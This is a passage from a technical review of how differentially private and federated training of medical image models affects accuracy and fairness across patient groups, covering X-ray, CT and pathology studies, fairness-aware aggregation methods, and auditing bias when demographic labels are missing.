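The experiments on digits and faces showed that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy for small groups, but results for medical images are less consistent. An early private X-ray model performed poorly for all patients. Later models lost little accuracy, and their gaps between patient groups stayed about the same. The newest experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what a model learned before private training. Nearly all of this work used pooled data, and the studies that were both federated and private included little analysis of patient groups.

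### A private model that failed everyone

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, ran an early broad test of differential privacy on health data. They trained a standard network to detect 14 diseases on the 112,120 chest X-rays in the NIH collection. Its average AUC was 0.84 without privacy and 0.49, no better than guessing, with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.84. The gap between men and women did not widen, but a model that guesses is equally bad for both, and the researchers thought the loss of accuracy had probably hidden any unfairness.

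The collapse may have been caused mainly by a training procedure that worked poorly with clipping and noise, rather than by the privacy guarantee. In another run, the AUC still fell to 0.51 even though the added noise was so small that epsilon was about 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy.

The paper's evidence about race comes from intensive-care records, not images. Suriyakumar and colleagues used records of 21,877 stays to train a simple model to predict which patients would die. Training it with privacy, at an epsilon of 3.54, lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.60. They then estimated how much each group's training records helped or harmed the predictions for test patients. For predictions about Black patients, the most helpful records were those of Black patients without privacy, but those of white patients with it. Similarly, the records of patients who died were the most helpful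 without privacy, but with it the most helpful were those of survivors, who were far more numerous.

The averages for race are less clear. For Black test patients, the average influence of Black patients' records fell from 0.44 to 0.12 with private training, where positive numbers mean the records helped. The influence of white patients' records fell further, from 0.48 to −0.40. Both private figures have standard deviations about ten times their size. The results fit the expectation that clipping reduces small groups' influence, but they are weak evidence of how much.

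### Private models that kept most of their accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*, obtained much better results with 193,311 radiologist-labelled chest X-rays from 45,016 patients at a university hospital in Aachen, Germany. They used a small network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. Its average AUC across eight findings was 0.897 without differential privacy, 0.874 at an epsilon of 7.89 and 0.831 at an epsilon of 0.29. The privacy guarantee applied to individual images.

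Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the share of correct predictions between groups. The models were slightly less accurate for patients over 70, by about the same amount with and without privacy. Differences between the sexes were small and showed no consistent trend with epsilon. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet their advantage over other patients grew as privacy became stronger. The researchers suspect that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients have fewer other illnesses and can cooperate better during imaging. This agrees with the earlier finding that a group's share of the data can matter less than how hard its images are to learn.

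The same study included a smaller test of detecting pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT scans from 1,625 patients. Each patient had one scan, so the privacy guarantee applied to each patient. The AUC was 0.997 without privacy, 0.993 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.956 at an epsilon of 1.06. No pretrained network was available for these scans. At an epsilon of about 1 or less, the model began to perform worse for older patients than for younger ones. The test set had only 325 scans, so the results for each age group are based on few patients.

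*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest check of patient groups. The team took a network pretrained on 14 million everyday images and trained it with differential privacy on two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| Collection | AUC without privacy | AUC at epsilon 8 | AUC at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
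| CheXpert | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Besides pretraining, they credit a network designed to work without batch normalisation, much larger batches than usual, careful tuning of the amount of noise, and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. Batch normalisation is a common technique that mixes information between images, so it conflicts with clipping each image's gradient.

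Berrada and colleagues grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and compared each group's AUC with the overall AUC. Averaged over 20 training runs, the gaps were similar for private models with an epsilon of 8 and non-private models. The two kinds of model differed more in smaller groups, where the private model's gap was sometimes better and sometimes worse. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need to be a minimum size for a private model to perform as well on it as a non-private one.

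Neither study fully shows whether private X-ray models miss more disease in some groups. AUC does not give the rate of missed disease at a particular cut-off, and the share of correct predictions combines missed disease with false alarms. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did measure underdiagnosis on the CT scans, and it followed broadly the same pattern as their main measure.

### What the model knows before private training

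A larger comparison three years later made pretraining its main subject. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries, with one image as the protected unit. They compared five starting points:

- random parameters;
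- ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs;
- DINOv3, a network that had learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled web images;
- ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR;
- private training on MIMIC-CXR.

The table gives averages over the five collections at an epsilon of at most 1. The worst-off group is the one with the lowest AUC among men, women, and patients aged under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 and over.

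| Starting point | Overall AUC | Fall in overall AUC due to privacy | Fall for the worst-off group | Age gap without privacy | Age gap with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.521 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| ImageNet | 0.668 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| DINOv3 | 0.732 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| MIMIC-CXR, private | 0.772 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| MIMIC-CXR, ordinary | 0.821 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.044 |

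A model pretrained on X-rays needs only small adjustments, so it depends less on the noisy gradients of private training. Pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet raised the AUC by 0.026 without privacy and by 0.153 with it. Part of this advantage may come from the learning rate, because the private runs pretrained on X-rays used half the rate of the others.

With private training, the worst-off group lost 0.008 to 0.031 more accuracy than patients overall for three of the five starting points, and about the same for the other two, random parameters and ImageNet. The age gap widened in the same three cases. These extra losses are small compared with the general loss of accuracy. Patients aged 70 and over were usually the worst-off group, although they were not a small minority in most of the collections.

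The model that started from random parameters had the smallest gap between age groups, but its AUC was close to 0.5, the level of chance, for every group. Its worst-off group had an AUC of 0.498, compared with 0.782 for the worst-off group of the model that started from ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR. Anyone comparing the models by the size of the gap alone would therefore have chosen a useless one, much as in the NIH experiment of 2020.

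Private training on a hospital's own images does not protect the MIMIC-CXR patients whose X-rays were used to pretrain the model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues extended the privacy guarantee to these patients by making the pretraining private too, with an epsilon of 7.93. This lowered the average AUC by 0.049 at the strictest setting and produced the widest age gap in the table, but the model still outperformed models pretrained on everyday images.

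Training fewer parameters also helped, since DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. One way to do this is LoRA, the method of small corrections that FairLoRA adapts for patient groups. On CheXpert, at an epsilon of at most 1, LoRA raised the AUC of the model pretrained on X-rays from 0.780 to 0.810. Without privacy, the AUC was 0.835.

The advantage of pretraining on X-rays did not carry over to every hospital. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained privately on four collections and tested on the Aachen images, the model pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.674 and the one with ordinary MIMIC-CXR pretraining scored 0.662. The Aachen images came mainly from intensive care, whereas the MIMIC-CXR patients had come to an emergency department. Pretraining on X-rays may therefore help patients less when they differ from those in the pretraining data.

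### Harder diagnoses tend to lose more

In the 2024 experiment on the Aachen X-rays, private training with an epsilon of 7.89 lowered the AUC by 0.038 for congestion but by only 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues noticed that the AUC tended to drop most for findings the ordinary model already diagnosed poorly. The number of images showing a finding had almost no relation to the drop. However, the correlation between difficulty and the drop in AUC was only 0.44 across eight findings, which could easily arise by chance.

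Further evidence comes from pneumonia diagnosis. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) examined where private models lose accuracy, using 110,525 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and two other collections. They kept a private network's embeddings, replaced the head that turns them into diagnoses with one trained without privacy, and measured how much accuracy improved.

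With an ImageNet start and an epsilon of 1, the new head raised the average AUC on PadChest from 0.745 to 0.825, compared with 0.888 without any privacy. More than half of the AUC lost to privacy therefore came from poor use of information that the embeddings still held. The improvement was 0.106 for pneumonia but only 0.056 for recognising X-rays with no finding. With a MIMIC-CXR start, the average improvement was only 0.034, but it was 0.096 for pneumonia. Training the new head uses the patients' images again, so it would need its own share of the privacy budget.

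This experiment did not compare patient groups, but when privacy protection reduces detection more for some diagnoses than others, it can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose it lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points for pneumonia and by 2 for fluid around the lungs, in every group. If pneumonia makes up 60% of group Y's cases and 20% of group X's, and fluid makes up the rest, the overall detection rate falls by 6.8 points for group Y and 3.6 for group X. Checking each diagnosis separately would miss this difference, because the gap between the groups does not change within either diagnosis.

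The loss of accuracy varies even more between types of image. Mohammadi and colleagues list a study of skin images in which accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at an epsilon of 10 and to 43% at an epsilon of 3. In another study, the accuracy of a model that detected contrast dye on CT scans fell only from 99.5% to 97.4% at an epsilon of 8. A hospital should therefore be cautious about applying chest X-ray results to dermatology, where differences in skin tone are also a central fairness concern.

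### Experiments that were federated as well as private

There is less evidence on federated training. In *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022) trained a model to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. They split 884 slides from a public archive into four sites by the institution that supplied them, and tested the model on slides from three other hospitals. Each site trained with DP-SGD, for a total epsilon of 2.90. The table gives accuracy, the share of slides the model classified correctly.

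| Training | Accuracy at the four sites | Accuracy at the three other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.648 to 0.709 | 0.556 to 0.701 |
| Federated and private | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Federated, not private | 0.823 | 0.741 |
| Pooled | 0.839 | 0.768 |

At the four sites, privacy did not seem to reduce accuracy, and federation improved it greatly. At the other hospitals, privacy lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and the private federated model was barely better than the best model from a single site. The test set for the four sites held only about 180 slides, so differences of a few points there mean little. When Adnan and colleagues varied the noise, accuracy was higher at an epsilon of 2.34 (0.832) than at an epsilon of 10.01 (0.782), even though a lower epsilon means more noise, which should reduce accuracy. They did not report results separately for any patient group.

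*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared differential privacy with two cryptographic methods. *Homomorphic encryption* lets the aggregator add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. *Secure multi-party computation* splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and the parties work together to combine them. One of the four datasets contained 4,320 brain MRI scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and the others contained digits, pictures of clothing and credit card payments. The researchers divided each dataset among 50 simulated sites, so each site had about 86 brain scans on average.

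This study defines fairness as similar performance at every site. Both cryptographic methods were fairer than differential privacy at an epsilon of 8, and they also lost less accuracy, especially when sites had different data. Encryption took much more computing. When the aggregator added the privacy noise, training on the brain scans became unstable because the noise overwhelmed the gradients.

The comparison favours cryptography partly because encryption and differential privacy protect different things. Encrypting an update is not meant to change what the model learns, so there is little reason for it to harm any site or group. But like secure aggregation, encryption does not limit what the finished model reveals, as differential privacy does. A federation that replaced differential privacy with encryption would therefore preserve fairness but lose that protection.

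Wasif and colleagues also varied how strongly training favoured sites with high losses. Under differential privacy, a stronger preference for these sites lowered accuracy and tended to increase leakage. They did not test whether any group of patients was better or worse off.

### How rarely researchers report patient groups

The lack of group results is typical. Mohammadi and colleagues found 74 studies of differential privacy in medical deep learning up to March 2025, but list only five that explicitly examined fairness between patient groups. Three of these used medical images, and only one, on chest CT, looked at race. The other two used health records and speech recordings. In the speech study, differential privacy harmed some age groups more than others.

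The list omits studies by Suriyakumar and colleagues and by Berrada and colleagues. Nine of the review's 29 studies that used DP-SGD were federated, but all five fairness studies trained on data in one place. Only three of the five compared several values of epsilon, so they offer little evidence of how gaps between groups change as privacy becomes stronger.

Some federated studies do not establish how private their models are. The review found that they often omit basic details, such as how the researchers calculated epsilon. Adnan and colleagues criticise an earlier federated study of microscope slides for adding noise to a model's parameters without first limiting how large they could be. Without such a limit, no amount of noise can guarantee differential privacy.

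### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main experiments. Arrows lead from the non-private result to the private results, which are in the same order as the epsilons.

| Study | Data | Epsilon | Protected unit | Overall result | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2020 | 112,120 chest X-rays | 0.84 | Image | AUC 0.84 → 0.49 | Sex: no wider gap, but the model was useless |
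| Berrada and colleagues, 2023 | About 600,000 chest X-rays in two collections | 8; 1 | Image | CheXpert AUC 0.900 → 0.892; 0.863 | Age, sex and race: similar gaps on average, more variable in small groups |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2024 | 193,311 chest X-rays | 7.89; 0.29 | Image | AUC 0.897 → 0.874; 0.831 | Age and sex: little added unfairness |
| The same | 1,625 abdominal CT scans | 8; 1.06 | Patient | AUC 0.997 → 0.993; 0.956 | Age and sex: older patients worse off at about 1 or less |
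| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2026 | 591,884 chest X-rays in five collections | At most 1 | Image | AUC 0.871 → 0.821 from X-rays; 0.846 → 0.668 from ImageNet | Age and sex: worst-off group's AUC fell by 0.059 to 0.177 |
| Adnan and colleagues, 2022, federated | 884 microscope slides | 2.90 | Slide | Accuracy at other hospitals 0.741 → 0.707 | None |
| Wasif and colleagues, 2025, federated | 4,320 brain MRI scans and three other datasets | 8 | A site's update | Less accurate than with encryption | None, only simulated sites |

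Better training explains much of the change since 2020. The 2026 pretraining experiments included the same NIH collection that Suriyakumar and colleagues used. At an epsilon of at most 1, the AUC was 0.592 after pretraining on ImageNet and 0.737 after ordinary pretraining on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.49 in 2020. The comparison is rough because the newer models covered only five findings instead of 14. Still, the early result is now best read as a failure of one training method rather than as evidence that private X-ray models cannot work.

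The more recent studies differ on whether everyday images are good enough for pretraining. On CheXpert, at an epsilon of about 1, Berrada and colleagues' model lost 0.036 in AUC, while the ImageNet-pretrained model in the 2026 experiments lost 0.146. Both models were pretrained on everyday photographs, but Berrada and colleagues used about ten times as many images and a larger network, and adapted the whole procedure to private training. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely have the resources for very large batches and long training. For most hospitals, a model pretrained on X-rays is probably more practical.

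Dataset size matters too, but 112,120 images did not guarantee success in the NIH experiment. The pancreatic cancer model did well with fewer than a thousand training scans, but its task was easy enough that the ordinary model made almost no mistakes. A small dataset is riskiest when the task is also hard and no suitable starting model exists.

The mildest results also depend on weaker protection than their epsilons suggest. Berrada and colleagues calculate that at an epsilon of 8, an attacker who has narrowed the search to 18 equally likely people can pick the right one at most half the time. That calculation assumes each person contributes one record. Patients in the Aachen collection averaged 4.3 X-rays, so an epsilon of 7.89 per image could mean an epsilon of about 34 for a patient with that many. Protecting each patient, rather than each image, at an epsilon of 7.89 would probably reduce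 accuracy further.

Most of these studies measured large groups. Men and women each make up at least a third of the patients in the main X-ray collections, and the age bands in the 2026 experiments span decades. The argument that clipping and noise erase a group's contribution applies mainly to much smaller groups. Among these image studies, only Berrada and colleagues looked at race or combinations of attributes, and their results became less predictable in the smaller groups.

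The three-site federation described at the start has 10,000 images, 500 of them from group Y. The X-ray collection closest to it in size is VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, with 12,000 training images. On that collection, at an epsilon of at most 1, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.594 with a model pretrained on ImageNet and 0.905 with one that had ordinary pretraining on MIMIC-CXR. For a federation of this size, the choice of starting model could matter more than anything the sites do during private training.

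## Can fairness be improved without weakening privacy?

A good starting model reduces the accuracy lost to private training, but it does not close gaps between patient groups. Closing those gaps conflicts with privacy in three ways. Some methods need each site's update or fairness score, which secure aggregation hides. Some make the model fit a small group so closely that its patients become easier to identify. And giving the most exposed sites less weight to protect them means the model learns less from their unusual patients.

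### Fair weighting when the updates are hidden

Many fairness methods can work from totals across sites. The FairFed method, for instance, needs the overall gap in detection rates between two groups. *FairFed* (2021) explains how the aggregator can compute this gap without seeing any one site's results. The sites first use secure aggregation to count all patients with disease in each group. Each site then divides the number of cases it detected in each group by that group's total across all sites, subtracts one result from the other, and sends the difference in masked form. The differences add up to the overall gap.

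Suppose the three-site federation has 2,000 patients with disease, 100 of them in group Y.

| Site | Group X detected | Group Y detected | Value sent under a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,440 of 1,600 | 10 of 12 | 1,440/1,900 − 10/100 = 0.658 |
| Middle | 252 of 280 | 6 of 8 | 252/1,900 − 6/100 = 0.073 |
| Small | 18 of 20 | 54 of 80 | 18/1,900 − 54/100 = −0.531 |
| Total | 1,710 of 1,900 | 70 of 100 | 0.200 |

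The aggregator obtains the gap, which is 20 percentage points. Without the mask, the small site's value of −0.531 would also reveal that most of group Y's detected cases came from that site.

FairFed's weights also depend on each site's own gap, but the aggregator doesn't have to know it. Once the aggregator announces the overall gap and the average mismatch, each site can calculate its own weight and multiply its update by that weight. The site then masks the weighted update and the weight and sends both, and the aggregator divides the total of the weighted updates by the total of the weights. This adds only a few numbers to each round. However, nobody can check whether a site has calculated its weight honestly.

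Fairness scores are worth hiding because they can help an attacker. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, ran a membership inference attack on a model trained on census records. The attacker generated synthetic records and trained imitation models on them to learn how a model responds to records it was trained on. When the imitation models had about the same gap in detection rates as the target, the attack's accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 63%.

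An aggregator that knows the sites' weights can also tell which site to attack. In a two-site federation with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shared model responded to the second site's training records almost as it did to records outside its training data. Its confidence on the first site's records depended much more on whether it had been trained on them.

Bendoukha and colleagues have the sites encrypt their updates and fairness scores, so that the aggregator can compute the weighted average without reading either. The encryption allows addition and multiplication but not division, so the sites do the final division after decrypting the result. The version of FairFed they used has a simple polynomial in place of the exponential function. Encryption added about 5% to the computation for models of up to two million parameters, whereas ResNet-50, the network in the mammography experiment, has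 about 25 million.

*Fairis* (2026) describes a method that weights sites by fairness scores, which the sites send unencrypted. The aggregator can therefore rank the sites by bias, although it does not see their results for each group. The paper lists computing the weights securely as future work.

A federation can also avoid site scores altogether by weighting patients. In *PrivFairFL* (2022), sites use secure multi-party computation to count how many people in the whole federation have each combination of group and outcome. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, get the same counts from ordinary secure aggregation, which needs no extra servers. In its basic form, the weight of a patient in group $s$ with diagnosis $y$ is

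$$W(s,y)=\frac{N}{4\,C(s,y)}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and $C(s,y)$ is the number with that combination. Each site applies these weights in its own training, so the aggregator never has to treat one site differently from another.

El Bacha and colleagues tested their system, SaFer-FL, on court records used to predict reoffending. Compared with federated averaging, it narrowed the gap in detection rates between the sexes from 12.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 70.4%. When each site also added a share of privacy noise, at a stated epsilon of 1, the gap was 7.0 points and accuracy was 68.0%. That epsilon calls for caution because the published algorithm has no clipping step and does not add up the privacy loss over the 300 training rounds. The group counts are also exact totals without noise, which could be revealing in a federation of two or three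 hospitals.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) reports that four encrypted counts from each site are enough to test a model for demographic parity, a measure of fairness. For each of two groups, the counts are the number of people the model flags and the number it does not. A test of equal opportunity would need counts of patients with disease instead.

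### Heavier weights can expose patients

In the three-site example, the formula gives each healthy patient in group X a weight of 0.33 and each patient with disease in group Y a weight of 25, which is 76 times as much. The model can then greatly lower its loss by memorising the 100 patients with disease in group Y, without learning what the disease generally looks like in that group.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, used membership inference to attack models trained to have similar error rates across groups. Fairness training increased leakage most for the disadvantaged groups it was meant to help, and the increase was larger when the training data was more biased. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) adds that stricter fairness limits raised the privacy risk, and attributes this to memorisation. If the model cannot find a general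 pattern for a group, it can still meet the limit by memorising the group's records.

Other evidence is less worrying. Bendoukha and colleagues cite one study in which fairness methods could make membership risk more equal between groups, and another in which most attacks became less accurate against fair models. Askari and Golnari erased demographic information, a method that gives no patient extra weight, and this narrowed underdiagnosis gaps while barely changing patients' exposure. The privacy risk may therefore come mainly from fairness methods that make a model depend heavily on a few people.

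The most direct remedy is to find more patients from the group. With 300 more group Y patients who have the disease, each one's weight would fall from 25 to about 6.4. If a federation cannot find them, differential privacy can limit each patient's influence whatever their weight. But ordinary DP-SGD also clips away much of the extra influence the weights were meant to provide. Some newer methods below try to avoid this.

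### Giving exposed sites less weight

*FinP* (Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki, 2026) tries to spread privacy risk more evenly across sites. It focuses on the *source inference attack*, in which an aggregator that has someone's record guesses which site the record came from. The aggregator runs the record through each site's model and picks the site whose model makes the smallest error. In a hospital federation, a correct guess would reveal where a patient was treated.

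FinP first estimates how much each site's model has overfitted its own data. A sharp rise in loss when the parameters change slightly is a sign of overfitting. Each site sends the aggregator two numbers that measure this sharpness. The aggregator calculates their average distance from the other sites' numbers and scales it to a score $\rho_k$ between 0 and 1.

One part of FinP changes training at the sites. Each site minimises

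$$L_k+\beta\,\rho_k\,\|J_k\|$$

where $L_k$ is its usual loss, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|J_k\|$ measures how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in the input. Sites with high scores must therefore learn smoother models, which memorise less. The other part changes the average. The aggregator gives each site the weight

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1-\rho_k}{\sum_i(1-\rho_i)}$$

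Suppose both sharpness measures are 10 at the large site, 12 at the middle one and 30 at the small one. The average differences from the other sites are 11, 10 and 19, so the scores are 0.58, 0.53 and 1. The weights are then 0.47, 0.53 and 0. The small site, which treats most of group Y, therefore has no influence on that round's model.

The formula gives a weight of zero to any site that differs most from the others on both measures. Such a site could even have an unusually flat loss, because the formula counts differences in either direction. With only two sites, both scores are 1 and the weights are undefined.

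Zhao and colleagues report that FinP cut the privacy gap between sites by up to 57.14% and kept the model's accuracy within 1.75 percentage points of standard federated averaging. The privacy gap is the difference in an attack's success rate between the most and least exposed sites.

| Data | Sites | Privacy gap, in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 10 | 28 → 12 | 77.6% → 78.5% |
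| Activity recorded by phone sensors | 30 | 48 → 48 | 77.0% → 75.2% |
| Handwriting, weak penalty | 10 | 40 → 37 | 65.0% → 64.2% |
| Handwriting, strong penalty | 10 | 40 → 41 | 65.0% → 60.1% |

None of the data were medical images. The 57.14% comes from the everyday images, where the attack's average success also fell from 30.9% to 10.1%, about chance level for ten sites. That test used a slower version of FinP, which weights sites by how far their updates are from the average update. On the activity data, another measure of unevenness fell by about 5%, but the gap did not change. On handwriting, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, well outside the 1.75-point range.

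FinP gives no formal privacy guarantee and assumes that the aggregator can see each site's model. Source inference relies on that access. Secure aggregation would remove it, and the exposed hospital could keep its full weight. For hospitals, this is a better defense against source inference than reducing the influence of unusual sites. Secure aggregation would not protect the finished model, so FinP's penalty on overfitting might still be useful there, but on the activity data the penalty alone did not make the risk more even.

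A federation can also lose diversity by choosing some sites less often, as Xu and colleagues do with sites that have small privacy budgets. In return, these sites can add less noise to each update, because the noise variance a site needs grows with the number of rounds it joins. A hospital that joins a quarter as many rounds can add noise with half the standard deviation.

### Separate clipping limits for each group

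DPSGD-F, a 2021 method, adjusts the clipping limit for each group during training, allowing larger gradients from groups that a single limit would affect most.

In the earlier batch of 950 patients from group X and 50 from group Y, raising group Y's limit from 1 to 5 would restore its total contribution from 50 to 250. But the noise has to hide the largest contribution any patient could make, so with a noise multiplier of 4, its standard deviation would rise from 4 to 20. The combined gradient would point in the right direction again, but relative to the noise, group Y's contribution would be no larger than before and group X's would be one-fifth as large.

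This may help explain why DPSGD-F needs a fairly large privacy budget. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found that, at an epsilon of 1, it did worse than ordinary DP-SGD for the worst-off group on two of three datasets. It improved at larger epsilons, which is consistent with its original tests at an epsilon of 6.55. Preserving unusual gradients may also weaken privacy. Zhao and colleagues argue that adaptive clipping can make source inference easier because it keeps the features that distinguish one site's update from another's.

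### Sampling more patients from the worst-off group

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues developed a method called ASC, which changes how often training uses each group's records as well as how it clips them:

1. The software estimates each group's loss, adds noise to the estimates, and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
2. It fills each batch in proportion to these weights. A group with a weight of 0.5 supplies half the batch.
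3. It sets a clipping limit for each group. The larger the share of a group's patients in the batch, the lower the limit, so that no group's patients use more than the planned privacy budget for the step.
4. It adds up all the clipped gradients, adds noise once, and updates the model.

Suppose a batch has 200 patients and the two groups have equal weights. ASC picks 100 patients from each group, which is 20% of the 500 in group Y but only about 1% of the 9,500 in group X. An ordinary batch would contain about ten patients from group Y, so the larger sample gives a steadier estimate of what the model should learn about that group. But training also uses each group Y patient's record more often, so those patients have a lower clipping limit.

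The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group at an epsilon of 1, with the average across groups in brackets. Loss reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies the gradients of disadvantaged groups before clipping.

| Method | Digits | Celebrity photographs | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2% (86.3%) | 64.4% (75.9%) | 46.3% (57.8%) |
| Loss reweighting | 62.8% (74.7%) | 28.3% (72.5%) | 44.9% (56.2%) |
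| DP-SGD | 20.4% (84.8%) | 16.7% (67.8%) | 0.9% (50.0%) |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5% (81.6%) | 8.8% (50.9%) | 3.8% (49.5%) |

ASC raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets without lowering average accuracy, but it was still right less than half the time for the worst-off group in the bank records. Those records were grouped by age and whether there was fraud. The photographs were grouped by sex and hair colour, and the digit images by digit, with 8 made rare.

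The guarantee covers a person's data and outcome but not their group membership, because the datasets it compares differ only by replacing one record with another from the same group. For a hospital, this means the patient's image and diagnosis have formal protection, while their recorded race does not. ASC needs group labels during training, but doctors can use the finished model without them.

All of these tests used pooled data. In a federation, either the hospitals would have to coordinate each batch, or each hospital would run ASC on its own patients. In the second case, a hospital with only a few patients from a group would use their records very often and have to clip the resulting gradients heavily.

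### Fair cut-offs in a private federation

Xue and Yu designed their method, FDP-Fair, for several sites from the start. It corrects the cut-offs after training instead of changing the gradients. Each site uses half its records to estimate how likely a positive outcome is for people with given features in each group. It adds noise to these estimates and sends them to the aggregator, which combines them. A person in group $a$ then gets a positive prediction if the estimated probability is at least

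$$\frac12\pm\frac{\tau}{2\pi_a}$$

where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of the population. The sign is plus for one group and minus for the other, and $\tau$ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within a chosen limit. If group Y makes up 5% of patients and $\tau$ is 0.01, its cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.40, while group X's rises only to 0.505.

Testing many values of the cut-off $\tau$ on the same records could use up the privacy budget, so the sites count scores in a way that limits each person's effect. A site might use the other half of its records to count how many scores fall into each of 64 narrow ranges, then 32 wider ones, and so on down to two. Each person affects only one count at each of these six levels. The site adds noise to every count before sending it to the aggregator, which can then test all the possible cut-offs without going back to the records.

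The privacy guarantee covers one person's whole record at a site, including the group label and the outcome, and each site can set its own epsilon. Xue and Yu also prove that, with high probability, the fairness gap exceeds the chosen limit by at most a small error, which shrinks as the data grow. They divide the accuracy lost to fairness into a part that exists without privacy and a part caused by the privacy noise. Both parts disappear if the most accurate classifier is already fair.

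On 48,842 census records and 40,000 law school records, FDP-Fair kept the gap within the limit but made more errors at smaller epsilons. Those tests used only one site. The tests with several sites used simulated data with two features. They also used the exact group shares instead of noisy ones, so they left out a small part of the noise needed for privacy.

Hospitals would have difficulty using FDP-Fair because it needs the patient's group to make a prediction, and its proof assumes that all sites have similar patients. It is designed for demographic parity, not equal opportunity, although Xue and Yu say that small changes would adapt it. It also becomes much less accurate as the number of features grows, so it could not work directly on the thousands of pixels in an X-ray. A federation could apply the same search for cut-offs to an image model's scores, but training that model would also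 use some of the privacy budget.

### Tests on medical images

None of the methods' experiments used medical images.

| Method | What its formal privacy guarantee covers | Are group labels protected? | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed with encryption | Each site's update and fairness score, hidden from the aggregator | Encryption hides each site's fairness score | Census and court records, photographs of faces |
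| SaFer-FL | Each site's update and counts, hidden from the aggregator | Masks hide each site's counts, but the totals are exact | Film ratings, court records |
| FinP | No formal guarantee | Not applicable, because it uses no group labels | Everyday images, activity, handwriting |
| ASC | One person's data and outcome | No | Digits, celebrity photographs, bank records |
| FDP-Fair | One person's whole record | Yes | Census and law school records, simulated data |

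The closest medical test is the brain MRI experiment by Wasif and colleagues, which measured fairness between sites rather than between patient groups. They combined differential privacy and encryption with three existing fairness methods: q-FedAvg, q-MAML and Ditto, which lets each site keep its own model close to the shared one.

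## How can hospitals check for bias when demographic data are protected?

Whichever fairness method a federation uses, an auditor has to test the finished model on patients from each group. For every test patient with the disease, the auditor needs to know whether the model detected it and which group the patient belongs to. Hospitals can usually work out whether the model detected the disease from their own records. The patient's group may be missing from the record, recorded differently at each site, or withheld because so few patients belong to it that a count could identify someone.

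### Missing and mismatched group labels

Imaging data often don't include patients' race. Disability is even harder to audit, because many hospital records list diagnoses but have no field for disability. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues point out in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) that collecting these details takes staff time and that privacy concerns limit what hospitals gather.

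Where hospitals do record race, their categories may not match. One hospital may ask about Hispanic ethnicity separately, so a patient can be both White and Hispanic, while another offers "Hispanic" as one choice in a single list. A 2024 revision of the federal standard moved to the single list and added a Middle Eastern or North African category, so a hospital that adopts it will have older records that don't match its newer ones. Some entries are the patient's own answer and others are a clerk's guess. The partners have to agree on common categories before they count anything, and those categories can be only as detailed as the least detailed site's records allow. If one hospital records only "Asian", the federation can't report separate results for all its Vietnamese and Indian patients.

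Missing entries can also bias the result. Suppose 100 patients in group Y have the disease, and the model detects it in 70 of them. Race is recorded for 60 of the 100, and the model detects the disease in 48 of those 60, or 80%. The other 40 were emergency patients whom nobody had time to ask about race. Their X-rays were taken in bed and are harder to read, and the model detects the disease in only 22 of them. An audit limited to patients whose race is recorded would put the group's detection rate at 80%, when the true rate is 70%.

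Statisticians sometimes estimate race from a patient's surname and neighbourhood, but errors in these estimates tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If the true detection rates for two groups are 90% and 70%, and a fifth of the patients assigned to each group belong to the other, the audit will show about 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20. A model that predicts race from the X-ray could also fill in missing labels, but it might make mistakes on the same images as the diagnostic model.

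### Searching for gaps without labels

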